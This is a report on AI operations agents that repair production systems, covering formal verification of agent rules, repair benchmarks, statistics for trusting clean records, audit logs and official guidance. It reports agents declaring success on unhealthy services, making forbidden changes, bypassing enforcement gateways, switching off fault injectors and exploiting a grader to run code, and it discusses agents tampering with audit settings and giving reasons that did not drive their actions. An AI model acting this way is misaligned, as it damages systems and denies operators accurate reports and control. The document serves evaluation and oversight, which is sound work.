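*LEANGUARD* (2026) keeps a journal of earlier events and checks each proposed call against the journal and a snapshot of the system's state. It doesn't count text in a tool's output as evidence, which should help against instructions planted in logs. One of its rules allows a change at most once, so an agent that added ten servers and lost the confirmation couldn't add ten more by retrying. LEANGUARD uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that its checker gives the answer the rules require on every possible history. Lean checks these proofs when an engineer builds the policy, so the agent doesn't wait for a new proof at each call. The proofs cover only whether the software applies the rules correctly, so they wouldn't catch a badly chosen rule.

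To prevent leaks, *FAVA* (2026) builds a graph of data sources, tools and destinations, and uses a solver to look for forbidden flows, such as a secret reaching the network. The solver either authorises a set of capabilities or returns a counterexample that blocks the action. The guarantee applies to the current graph, so FAVA runs the solver again as new events occur. The guarantee also depends on how the data is labelled, so FAVA, like Microsoft's filter for secrets, can't stop a secret that hasn't been recognised as one.

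Other contracts give weaker assurance than a proof. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework that gives statistical guarantees and limits how far an agent's behaviour may drift. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a rule that operations teams could use now, though the paper offers no proofs or controlled experiment. Under this rule, a contract should record whether each required piece of evidence arrived, came back empty, failed to load or was out of date. If the logging service is down, for example, an agent may find no errors and conclude that there were none. Song's rule would require it to name the missing evidence and either hold back or hand the decision to a person.

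### Four claims that sound alike

"We have proved that the agent can't do this" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Does a proof about the rules cover it? | How it could fail in the server example |
|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid the action | Yes, under stated assumptions | The agent removes the tag and then restarts the server |
| The enforcement point sees every action | No | The agent uses a key it found in a file and avoids the gateway |
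| The rules express what the operator meant | No | An engineer typed "Critical" and the rule looks for "critical" |
| The permitted action is wise | No | The agent restarts an untagged server at the busiest hour |

Automated reasoning can prove that an agent's rules forbid an action, provided the solver reaches an answer and its assumptions are true. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's statement that automated reasoning can prove or disprove statements with "100% certainty", which is fair for this claim under those conditions. Dickson praises AWS for listing the assumptions in its documentation. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof does not cover errors such as an identity check wrongly returning "verified". Some questions also get no conclusive answer.

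A proof covers every scenario in the model, while a test covers only one. The proof no longer applies when the model changes. Rule 3 in the server example was sound until the agent got a tool for changing tags, although nobody had edited the rule. Wheatley explains the method incorrectly, writing that a policy which holds in one scenario can be trusted in all of them and that companies will therefore have to test each rule only once.

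**The enforcement point sees every action.** The same article calls the resulting rules "unbreakable", but they would be only if every route to production passed through the gateway or sandbox. The agent at PocketOS, for example, sent its deletion request straight to the hosting company. CBINEWS reports a narrower claim in AWS's documentation, which says that the permission check covers the particular runtime and gateway the customer names and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another gateway.

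Engineers can prove some facts about enforcement separately. LEANGUARD does this for its checker, and AWS says it has formally verified the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Neither proof rules out a second route that nobody included in the model, such as the one Azure SRE Agent used to shut down its virtual machine.

A proof cannot show that the rules express what the operator meant. As Dickson notes, mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one. A language model derives Greenlight's rules from a company's documents, which may be out of date or leave out exceptions that only a few long-serving employees know. AWS says the results of a related product, which checks a model's answers against a policy, depend on how well the customer has defined the policy (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy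 refinement workflows* (2026)).

Some intentions are also hard to express as formulas. "Avoid risky changes at busy times" can't become a rule like "no drains when traffic is above 70% of capacity" until someone chooses the number. The difficulty of checking a rule also depends on the agent's tools. It is easy to compare a server's name with a list, but if a tool can run any command, the checker has to work out what the command will do.

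*AutoCedar* reduces the risk in machine-written rules by calculating a fixed target from documents that people have reviewed, before the model writes anything. The solver then compares the model's policy with the target, which people still have to get right. Greenlight's preview of blocked calls is a useful check, but past logs may not include the rare repair that a new rule would block. Dickson advises operators to run new rules in a mode that only logs what the rules would have stopped, and to name an owner for each rule.

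Proof that an agent's action is permitted does not show that the action is wise. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented Greenlight as a way to let agents do complex work alone. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports his keynote claim that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success. (It is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.) But Greenlight can block only errors that break a rule, and a blocked agent still has to find another way to finish. If half of the errors break a rule and the agent recovers every time, the error rate falls to 0.05% and the chance of success rises to about 61%. That is a real gain, but far from the "mathematical certainty" that the article attributes to the service.

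The remaining errors in that calculation are permitted actions that happen to be wrong. At Anthropic, Claude recommended adding servers when the problem was a cache fault. A rule against adding servers would still have been a bad one, because adding servers is sometimes the right repair. Dickson advises keeping a person involved in anything irreversible until people have reason to trust the rules.

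## What do tests show about agents' ability to repair systems?

Operators can use tests to estimate how often an agent will pick the right repair from those its rules permit, which a proof about the rules can't show. Researchers break a system on purpose, let the agent work on it, and count its successes and failures.

### How a benchmark breaks a system and scores the repair

SREGym is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing agents. Clark and colleagues install an application, such as a hotel booking site, on a Kubernetes cluster and send it simulated customer traffic. Software then introduces a fault, for example by giving one service the wrong network port, removing a setting that a program needs, or making a disk return errors. The agent has up to half an hour to investigate and repair the system.

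The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly, and judged how far the damage had spread. An expert who graded 100 diagnoses agreed with the model on 95. After the repair, ordinary software checks whether the fault is gone and customers' requests succeed again.

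SREGym gives the agent one incident at a time, so it doesn't test whether the agent would have noticed the problem. In SRE-Marathon, which does test this, Tian and colleagues wake the agent every two minutes and show it all the alerts so far, and the agent has to work out which alerts share a cause.

Researchers have to choose carefully which faults to test agents on. Some benchmarks create faults with a tool that keeps dropping network packets or killing programs. Clark and colleagues point out that the only real repair is then to stop the tool, which wouldn't be present in a real outage.

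Two benchmarks from early 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, were easier to pass. AIOpsLab counted a repair as successful if every service was running afterwards, and ITBench if the alert had cleared, which often took only a restart. Agents could also find the fault injector running in the cluster and switch it off. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS, the agent that undoes its failed repairs, resolved just over half of the incidents it was given from the two benchmarks. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it repaired 83% of the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from them for SREGym. The two sets of problems differ, but the older tests are no longer very hard for a good agent.

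### Finding the cause in recorded incidents

Many benchmarks test only diagnosis, because recorded data is cheaper to use than a live system. OpenRCA, from 2025, has 335 cases and tests whether a model can find the cause of a failure in tens of gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. According to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong models solve well under half of the cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that, among five models tested on OpenRCA, the most common kinds of mistake were the same for weaker and stronger models.

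Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether models can find the causes of 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents. A model that misses any cause of an incident scores zero on it. Naming components that weren't causes also lowers the score, so a model that names both causes of an incident and one wrong component gets 67%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at the launch in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Longer investigations didn't help at the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to report symptoms as causes.

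Lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle to agents repairing systems. Rootly, a company building its own operations agent, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.7% on its benchmark of SRE skills.

A model can also name the right cause for the wrong reasons, so OpenRCA 2.0 checks the path from the original fault to the visible symptoms. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that models on this test found a correct root-cause service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path to it only 61.5% of the time. The second figure matters to an engineer who approves a repair because the agent's evidence looks sound.

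### Repairing a live test system

SREGym requires the agent to repair the system as well as explain it. The table shows results from the runs that did not include distracting minor faults.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, on 13 new kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
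| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

The last column covers failures that earlier benchmarks left out, such as hardware faults and several faults that reinforce each other. In one problem, a disk intermittently returned errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

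The figures in that column are rough, because each comes from only 39 runs. When Clark and colleagues added distracting faults, Claude Code's score on the new problems rose from 28.2% to 48.7%. Distractions are unlikely to help an agent, so much of that rise is probably chance. Across all 90 problems, distractions made every agent's diagnoses worse. The agents usually pursued the first plausible anomaly, and some dismissed evidence of the real fault because it didn't fit their explanation.

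Agents often repaired a system after submitting a wrong diagnosis. The published rates imply that such cases made up about 30% of successful repairs by STRATUS with Sonnet and about 20% of those by Claude Code. Some of these agents realised their mistake when the failure persisted, as an operator would want, while others applied a familiar repair to a familiar symptom and it happened to work.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a valid repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, R2Act, in which models chose an invalid repair for between 39.5% and 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

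Incident-Arena tests newer models and defines success more strictly. Its 20 tasks use two real business applications and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. The agent has narrow permissions and an hour to work. After the agent finishes, software measures errors and delays for three minutes while traffic continues. Other checks restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. They also fail an agent that damaged protected data or made changes outside the task's limits.

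GPT-6 Astra passed 64.3% of the time at its best reasoning setting. Its average across all settings was 59%, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 44% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 26% to 39% for the other seven models. Each setting had only three trials per task, so the gap between the top two could be due to chance. Longer reasoning helped only slightly. Among the eight models with five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

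Fu and colleagues sorted the failures from all 3,000 trials. A trial can appear in more than one row. (They count 1,948 failures, although their pass rates imply about 1,860, so some of these figures may be slightly off.)

| What went wrong | Trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not last | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
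| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

Agents usually made their first correct change within a few minutes but often still failed the trial. In 1,638 trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet 41% of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, often because the agent had left behind a backlog or duplicated records. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, in many cases because the agent kept adjusting a setting it had already corrected. In 595 trials the agent fixed only some of a system's several faults, and in 549 of those it reported that it had finished.

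An operator therefore shouldn't let the agent decide when an incident is over. Separate software can monitor the service under real traffic, as Google's Actus does after a mitigation.

### Counting harm as well as repairs

A simple pass rate does not distinguish between an agent that does nothing and one that makes the outage worse, since both count as failures. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that the consequences are very different. For example, restarting a service that holds unfinished work can corrupt that work, and rolling back a healthy copy removes capacity just as demand rises.

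Agents made forbidden changes in 448 trials, about 15% of the total, which is one measure of harm. In 261 of them, the agent changed a part of the system unrelated to the fault. But Fu and colleagues hid the checks from the agents, so some of these changes may have been reasonable repairs that the task's author hadn't foreseen.

Tian and colleagues measure harm more directly by running the same faults with no agent at all. SRE-Marathon injects about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at once. If D is the amount of customer traffic that fails or is slow during a run, the degradation level is

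100 × D(with agent) / D(no action)

A level above 100 means that customers would have been better off without the agent. Six of the 18 combinations of agent and model exceeded 100. The best level was 77.4 and the worst was 150.5. An agent called ORBIT apparently made no changes to the system but still scored 92.8 with one model and 98.6 with the other, so a difference of several points can be chance.

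The benchmark's main score gives credit for each stage of handling an incident. For each fault, let a, b and c be 1 if the agent grouped the alerts correctly, found the cause, and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. Let d be 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation during the run. The score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc)/3

No agent in these tests repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The highest score was 41.3, while an agent that found every cause but repaired nothing would have scored 67. A set of fixed rules with no AI came second. The conditions were harsh, with each fault lasting four to 12 minutes and agents given under two minutes per turn. The tests also used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Stronger models with more time would surely do better, but a large outage can put an agent under similar time pressure.

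Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, which tests repairs to live databases. Human administrators repaired 93.4% of the scenarios safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Fu and colleagues don't say which model that system used, but the gap is large enough to make an operator cautious about letting agents repair databases.

Few repair benchmarks include false alarms, in which the right response is to change nothing. Of the 13 that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully includes such cases, and it tests diagnosis from recordings. The weakest model tested on it invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Such errors are a nuisance in a report, but they could cause an outage if the model also made repairs.

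### How Google tests its agents

Public benchmarks use other people's systems, so Google also tests its agents on its own incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of labels that record the right response to an incident. Human experts verify Gold labels. Software generates Silver labels, which Google calibrates against the Gold labels and holds to a minimum quality. Software also assigns Bronze labels, using rules of thumb.

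Every night, Google runs its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model compares each agent's reasoning, investigation and tool calls with the expert record. Ordinary software checks whether the final action exactly matches the correct one. For example, if the correct action is to roll back a particular program to a particular version, an agent that answers only "roll back" gets no credit.

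Exact matching prevents an agent from passing with vague advice. But it penalizes a different repair that would also have worked, and it doesn't distinguish a harmless wrong answer from a disastrous one. To assess potential harm, an operator would need to grade the wrong answers by how much damage they could do.

Google collects many Gold labels during real incidents. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests a description of what the engineer did, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. This saves work, but a tired engineer may accept a description that is slightly wrong. The label also records the repair that worked, which may not have been the best one.

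Faulty labels can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 repairs and 900 are right, so its true precision (the share of proposed repairs that are right) is 90%. If 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, its measured precision could be anywhere from 80%, if all the faulty labels are on right repairs, to 100%, if they are all on wrong ones.

| | Wrong labels spread at random | Wrong labels that repeat the agent's mistakes |
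|---|---|---|
| Right repairs that a wrong label marks as wrong | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong repairs that a wrong label marks as right | 0 | 80 |
| Repairs that match their labels | 810 | 960 |
| Observed precision | 81% | 96% |

The second case is more dangerous, and it could easily arise if the labeling software uses a model similar to the agent's. For example, both might wrongly blame rising demand for a cache fault, and the evaluation would record a success.

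Experts can correct the figure by checking a sample of the matches and a sample of the mismatches. In the second case, they would find that about 91.7% of the 960 matches and half of the 40 mismatches were right. The true precision is 0.96 × 0.917 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 90%. Google similarly has experts review a varied sample of incidents to estimate true precision from observed precision. It requires "statistically significant" success on Gold data before an agent may act without approval, but it hasn't published the required rate, the number of incidents or its agents' scores.

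The model that judges reasoning can also be wrong. Clark and colleagues' judge agreed closely with an expert because it had the true cause and a checklist. Fu and colleagues gave models the vaguer task of spotting agents that were trying to cheat in Incident-Arena, and these judges sometimes agreed poorly with one another.

### What Google's field results measure

Google has also measured how much AI helps its on-call engineers. One system suggests a probable cause for each incident and ways to verify it. In A/B tests, which compare similar incidents with and without the suggestion, the system reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Google's investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant evidence on one page, reduced the time by roughly 44% for the incidents they support.

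The 10% figure is better supported than the 44% figure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say that the 44% comes from an A/B test, and the dashboards may mostly cover familiar faults, which engineers fix faster anyway. If incidents covered by a dashboard would take 28 minutes without one and other incidents take 50, comparing the two groups would show a 44% reduction even if the dashboards had no effect. Google may have made a fairer comparison, but it gives no details, and it publishes no sample size or margin of error for either figure.

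Both figures measure how much a system helps people, who can ignore a bad suggestion. A system that was right only half the time might still save an engineer several minutes on average, but if an agent carried out the same suggestions without asking, half of its changes would be wrong. Google's AI Operator does act alone in minor incidents, and Google reports thousands of runs but not how often they succeeded or caused harm.

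### How many clean repairs justify trust?

Suppose an operator lets an agent make n repairs and none causes harm. If the chance of harm on each repair is p, and the repairs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record alone can't show that.

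| Harmless repairs in a row | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Time needed at ten repairs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 7 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 6 years |

If one repair does harm, the operator needs about 475 repairs in total, instead of 300, to show that the rate of harmful repairs is below 1%. Google can collect thousands of repairs quickly, but a small company may never collect enough to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 1,000 repairs a year would average one harmful repair a year, which is tolerable if the harm is a short outage but not if it is a permanent loss of data.

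Public benchmarks are too small to provide this evidence. If an agent solved all 90 of SREGym's problems, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3.3%. If it solved all 20 of Incident-Arena's tasks, the bound would be about 14%. Repeating each task many times would measure the agent's consistency but wouldn't add new kinds of incident.

The same problem affects repairs in production. Three hundred restarts of one service with one recurring fault are closer to a single test than to 300. If the 300 repairs instead covered 20 kinds of incident, and the agent always behaved the same way within each kind, the operator would effectively have 20 trials and a bound of 14%.

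The operator also has to notice the failures. If monitoring catches only half of the harmful repairs, 300 repairs with no detected harm support an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of harmful repairs, not 1%. Many of the bad repairs in Incident-Arena looked fine until a restart undid them, so checking a service only once, just after the repair, would miss some of the harm.

### New models, new tools and unusual outages

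The calculation assumes that future repairs resemble past ones. Changing the model alone can break that assumption. In SRE-Marathon, one agent caused 50% more disruption than taking no action when it used Kimi K2.5, but about 6% less with GPT-5.6 Luna. Another agent did better with Kimi than with Luna. A better model will usually make fewer mistakes, but it may make different ones. Developers now release models faster than most operators can collect 3,000 repairs.

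An agent's clean record of restarting servers doesn't show how it would use a new tool that changes their tags. The operator can keep using that record as evidence about restarts, provided the new tool doesn't change when or how the agent restarts servers, and start a new record for tag changes.

Unusual outages are harder to allow for because they may be missing from an agent's record. Suppose an agent does harm in 0.1% of routine incidents but in 20% of unusual ones. In a year with 300 routine incidents and no unusual ones, it would have about a 74% chance of doing no harm. The operator might then trust it with an unusual outage. The fall in scores on SREGym's new problems suggests that such a gap is realistic but doesn't show how large it would be for a particular agent.

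An operator can reduce this risk by giving the agent authority only over the kinds of incident in its record. Google does this by limiting independent action to specific, well-defined cases. But an unusual outage can look routine at first, so the agent also has to recognise when an incident is outside those limits.

### Replaying incidents and injecting faults

Replaying past incidents is most useful for testing a new model. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) stores snapshots of 754 incidents covering 57 types of fault and lets an agent query them with ordinary diagnostic tools. An operator with a similar archive could test a new model on hundreds of incidents overnight instead of waiting months for new ones. Replaying the same incidents after an update can also show whether it has broken something that used to work.

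A replay can also test whether the agent looked for the right evidence. Fu and colleagues report a root-cause accuracy of 76% on Cloud-OpsBench but an "evidence-closure" rate of only 38%, which suggests that many correct answers lacked full support.

But a recording shows only the effects of the repairs that were actually made. If the engineers restarted a service and the agent would have drained the site, the effect of the drain is unknown. Clark and colleagues also object that snapshots remove much of the skill of troubleshooting, because the agent can't probe the system and watch how it responds. The agent may also already have access to the answer. Google gives AI Operator examples of how experts handled similar incidents, so a fair replay has to exclude any example drawn from the incident under test.

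Operators can inject faults into a running copy of the system to see what a repair does and to test rare outages before they happen. They could switch off the logging service halfway through an investigation to see whether the agent stops, which Azure SRE Agent failed to do before it shut down a virtual machine. They could also send a false alarm to see whether the agent leaves the system alone.

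The mix of faults should depend on the purpose of the test. To estimate how often an agent will do harm, an operator needs faults in roughly the proportions that occur in production. Tian and colleagues base their mix on a study of serious incidents at a large cloud service, in which 27% came from bugs in code and 16.4% from dependencies. To find an agent's weaknesses, it is better to include a much larger share of rare faults. The resulting failure rate will overstate the risk in normal use unless the operator weights each kind of fault by how often it occurs in production.

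Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, or attack the test itself. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, an agent exploited a flaw to run code on the machine that graded it. A test that injects small faults into production would be harder for an agent to recognise, but it exposes real customers to both the fault and the repair. Operators can start with faults that affect little traffic and that they know how to reverse quickly, but the most serious outages will then remain the least tested.

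## What evidence can an operator get from outside the developer?

Most of what operators can read about AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent comes from AWS and Microsoft. Operators can't inspect the model or the harness's code, and they often have to choose an agent before testing it. They can ask for several kinds of evidence, but each covers only some of what they need to know.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
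|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What the developer claims the agent can and can't do | Whether the claims are true and up to date |
| SOC 2 report | An outside auditor's opinion of the company's security controls over a set period | Whether the agent chooses good repairs |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a system for managing information security | Whether the agent chooses good repairs |
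| ISO 42001 certificate | The company has a system for managing its AI | How a particular agent behaves |
| Penetration test | Which weaknesses hired attackers found in the time they had | Weaknesses they missed or that later updates introduced |
| Model system card | How the model's developer tested the model, and the results | How the model behaves with this agent's tools and instructions |
| Independent evaluation | How the agent performed in tests that its developer didn't run | How it performs with other permissions, versions and incidents |
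| Contract | What the developer must disclose, and who pays for which losses | How likely a loss is |

Documentation is useful because outsiders can test it. In a trial, for example, Takayama found evidence of the internal limits that AWS describes.

Certificates are harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary automation. An auditor might check that a company restricts employees' access to customer data and follows its own procedure for releasing software. Neither check would show whether the agent will restart the wrong server. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron argue in *The CASE Framework* (2026) that certifying ordinary automation also certifies its behaviour, because engineers fix that behaviour in advance. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads and remembers, so the same certified software can act differently from one incident to the next.

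### What AWS and Microsoft publish

AWS lists DevOps Agent as "in scope" for 19 compliance programmes, including SOC and several ISO standards but not ISO 42001. AWS adds that its auditors "will review and test" the agent in the next audit cycles, though a buyer could easily take the listing to mean that they already have. Under AWS's general rule, a generally available feature is in scope unless AWS excludes it, and auditors test it at the next opportunity, so a feature can be in scope before any auditor has examined it.

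Certifications and audit reports can also be out of date. AWS's list of ISO-certified services, last updated on 1 June 2026, included Bedrock AgentCore but not DevOps Agent, though AWS may have added it since. AWS issues SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering 12 months, according to its *SOC FAQs*. The reports announced in *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) cover a period that ended on 31 March, almost five months before AWS introduced directed actions. If the next report covers the year to 30 September, the auditor will have had only about five weeks of directed actions to examine.

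Microsoft's security overview for Azure SRE Agent describes its isolation, credentials, data storage and logging, but doesn't mention certifications. Azure's general audits may still cover the agent. A buyer should ask for a report that names the agent and check which months it covers.

Buyers should also ask what a penetration test included. Testers who attacked only the web portal may never have planted text in a log or tried to get the agent to misuse its permissions.

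To find the right system card, an operator has to know which model the agent uses. Azure SRE Agent records the name of the model each time it calls one. In its June 2026 security documentation, AWS said only that its agent uses models with "AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections". ASL-3 is Anthropic's term, so the models are presumably versions of Claude, but the system cards differ between versions. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to prevent the theft of its models and their use in making weapons, so an operator can learn little from the label about how well the agent handles an outage.

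Independent evidence on these two products comes mostly from engineers' trials, such as Takayama's. SREGym and Incident-Arena are larger than these trials, but SREGym's published results cover coding agents and a research system, and Incident-Arena's results compare models.

A contract can require the developer to give notice before changing the model, report incidents promptly and hand over logs, though it can't directly make the agent safer. The operator should also compare any limit on compensation with its possible losses. For example, a refund of a year's fees would cover little of the cost of losing a company's customer records.

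### What governments recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026).

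Taken literally, that rules out letting an agent repair an important production service. But the six agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. Their recommendations include:

- A person approves each high-impact action beforehand. The system's designer or operator decides which actions need approval, and never leaves that decision to the agent.
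- Agents have no write access to logs, and any request to delete logs waits for a person.
- Agents get credentials for privileged actions only when they need them.
- Organisations test agents in a sandbox, stage attacks on them, and keep a way to return to a version that behaved well.
- Monitoring software flags differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did.

The agencies give "system resets" as an example of an action that needs approval. Restarting a production service probably counts, so an Azure response plan that does this in Autonomous mode goes against the advice.

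The guidance is voluntary and sets up no inspections or penalties. The agencies also concede that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, so an operator could follow every recommendation and still be unable to show that its agent is secure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more formal standards. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and asked the public to submit information on agent security by 9 March.

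NIST is still asking questions about agents' identities. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether an identity should last for only one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke an agent's keys. An identity for each task would make it easier to trace a change to the incident that prompted it. NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's paper doesn't set any requirements yet.

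NIST also plans security controls for agents. Its control catalogue, SP 800-53, applies to computer systems in general, and an "overlay" adapts it to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but by December 2026 NIST had posted only an outline of an overlay for predictive AI. (The project had "AI" in its name until October, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order on federal terminology.) US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, so a finished overlay could give their assessors something specific to check. Private companies would probably adopt it voluntarily or because a customer insisted.

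### A developer's advice to its customers

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, is based on five principles. Companies should identify each agent separately from the person it works for, limit its authority to the current task, and treat everything it reads as untrusted. They should also ensure that the limits hold even when the agent is mistaken, and plan each deployment around where the agent runs and what it can access.

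The guide's most useful idea for an operations team is the "maximum completed effect", the most serious action an agent can finish before someone or something else has to decide. For Azure SRE Agent in Review mode, that might be acknowledging an alert or starting a GitHub workflow. In Autonomous mode, it is the worst change that the agent's role permits and Microsoft doesn't block. The operator can work this out from the agent's settings without knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

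OpenAI and the government agencies disagree about how much inconvenience from controls is worthwhile. The agencies want organisations to prioritise containing and reversing damage over efficiency until standards mature. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards unsupervised agents. Both concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI sells agents and benefits from their wider use. It also states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Nobody checks whether companies follow OpenAI's guide.

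### One restart in the audit record

Once an operator is using an agent, the agent's audit records provide more evidence. In Microsoft's example, PagerDuty reports high memory use on a service named prod-api at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%, that nobody has deployed new software recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, a person approves it, and memory falls to 42%.

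Microsoft's *Audit agent actions* describes nine types of event that the agent records in Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service. AWS splits the record between the agent's journal and CloudTrail, its general audit log. The table shows where an investigator would look for each fact about the restart, or about a comparable change on AWS.

| Question | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
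| What or who started the work? | Incident event, with the alert's ID, its source and the response plan | CloudTrail, with the person, time and internet address behind each request to the agent |
| Who approved the change? | Approval event | CloudTrail |
| Which identity made it? | Audit trail, with the agent and its managed identity | CloudTrail, with the role |
| What evidence did the agent have? | Tool events, with the input and result of each call | Journal, with each reasoning step and action |
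| What changed? | Command event, followed by the agent's check of the result | Journal and CloudTrail |

On Azure, a shared trace ID links the events that belong to one request. The incident event records whether the agent was in Review or Autonomous mode. An operator can search for incidents marked "autonomous" to find response plans left on their default setting.

Microsoft doesn't list the fields in the approval event, so an operator should approve a test action and check that the event includes the approver's name. When the agent borrows an Administrator's credentials to run a command, it does show who granted them.

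AWS and Azure protect their agents' records differently. AWS's agent can't edit its journal entries. The Azure agent's events go to a resource in the customer's own account, and an agent with broad rights over that resource might be able to change the resource's settings. Even with Reader permissions, the agent can change some monitoring settings, possibly including those of its own audit log. An operator can test this, and can reduce the risk by sending copies of the events to an account the agent can't reach.

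OpenAI's minimum audit record covers much the same facts as the table, plus the policy that applied and any decisions to block an action. OpenAI also advises companies to leave out or mask sensitive content, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a complete record. Azure's tool events include what each tool returned, so a password in a configuration file could end up in the audit log.

The agent's software writes most of these records, so an investigator should compare them with records from other systems. PagerDuty has its own record of the alert. Azure's Activity Log records management operations independently of the agent, and the service's monitoring shows when memory fell. If the agent reports one restart and the Activity Log contains two, the Activity Log is more likely to be right.

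### Why the written reasons may not be the real ones

Azure SRE Agent gives reasons when it proposes a restart, and AWS's journal contains the agent's reasoning at every step. Those reasons may not have led to the action, although engineers naturally assume they did.

A model chooses each word through a huge calculation that people can't read directly, and its written reasoning is part of the output. The model uses what it has already written to choose the next words, so the reasoning can affect the action. But factors it never mentioned can also affect the action, and some of the stated reasons may have made no difference. In Microsoft's demonstration with the online shop, the agent miscalculated how far the memory limit fell short but still chose a sensible new one, so the wrong figure probably didn't determine the repair.

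The agent gave three pieces of evidence for restarting prod-api: rising memory, no recent deployment and the successful restart in January. Perhaps the January restart alone would have led it to propose this one. In that case, the agent might propose a restart next time for a fault that a restart can't fix, and again list whatever measurements it had found as evidence.

An operator can investigate this by rerunning the incident in a test system and changing one piece of evidence at a time. Suppose the agent proposes a restart in 19 of 20 runs with the original evidence. If it still does so in 18 of 20 runs when the operator changes memory usage to a steady 40%, the memory usage reading had little influence, regardless of the agent's written explanation. If the number falls to three when the operator removes the agent's memory of the January case, the proposal depended mostly on that case.

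The agencies recommend interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, but the customer of a hosted agent has no access to the model's internals. Customers can more easily follow the agencies' advice to compare an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour. This comparison would catch an agent that announced one restart and performed two, but not one that did what it had announced for a different reason. Tool calls and their results are much stronger evidence because they show what the agent had read before it acted, though not how much weight it gave each item.

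### Microsoft's five questions as tests

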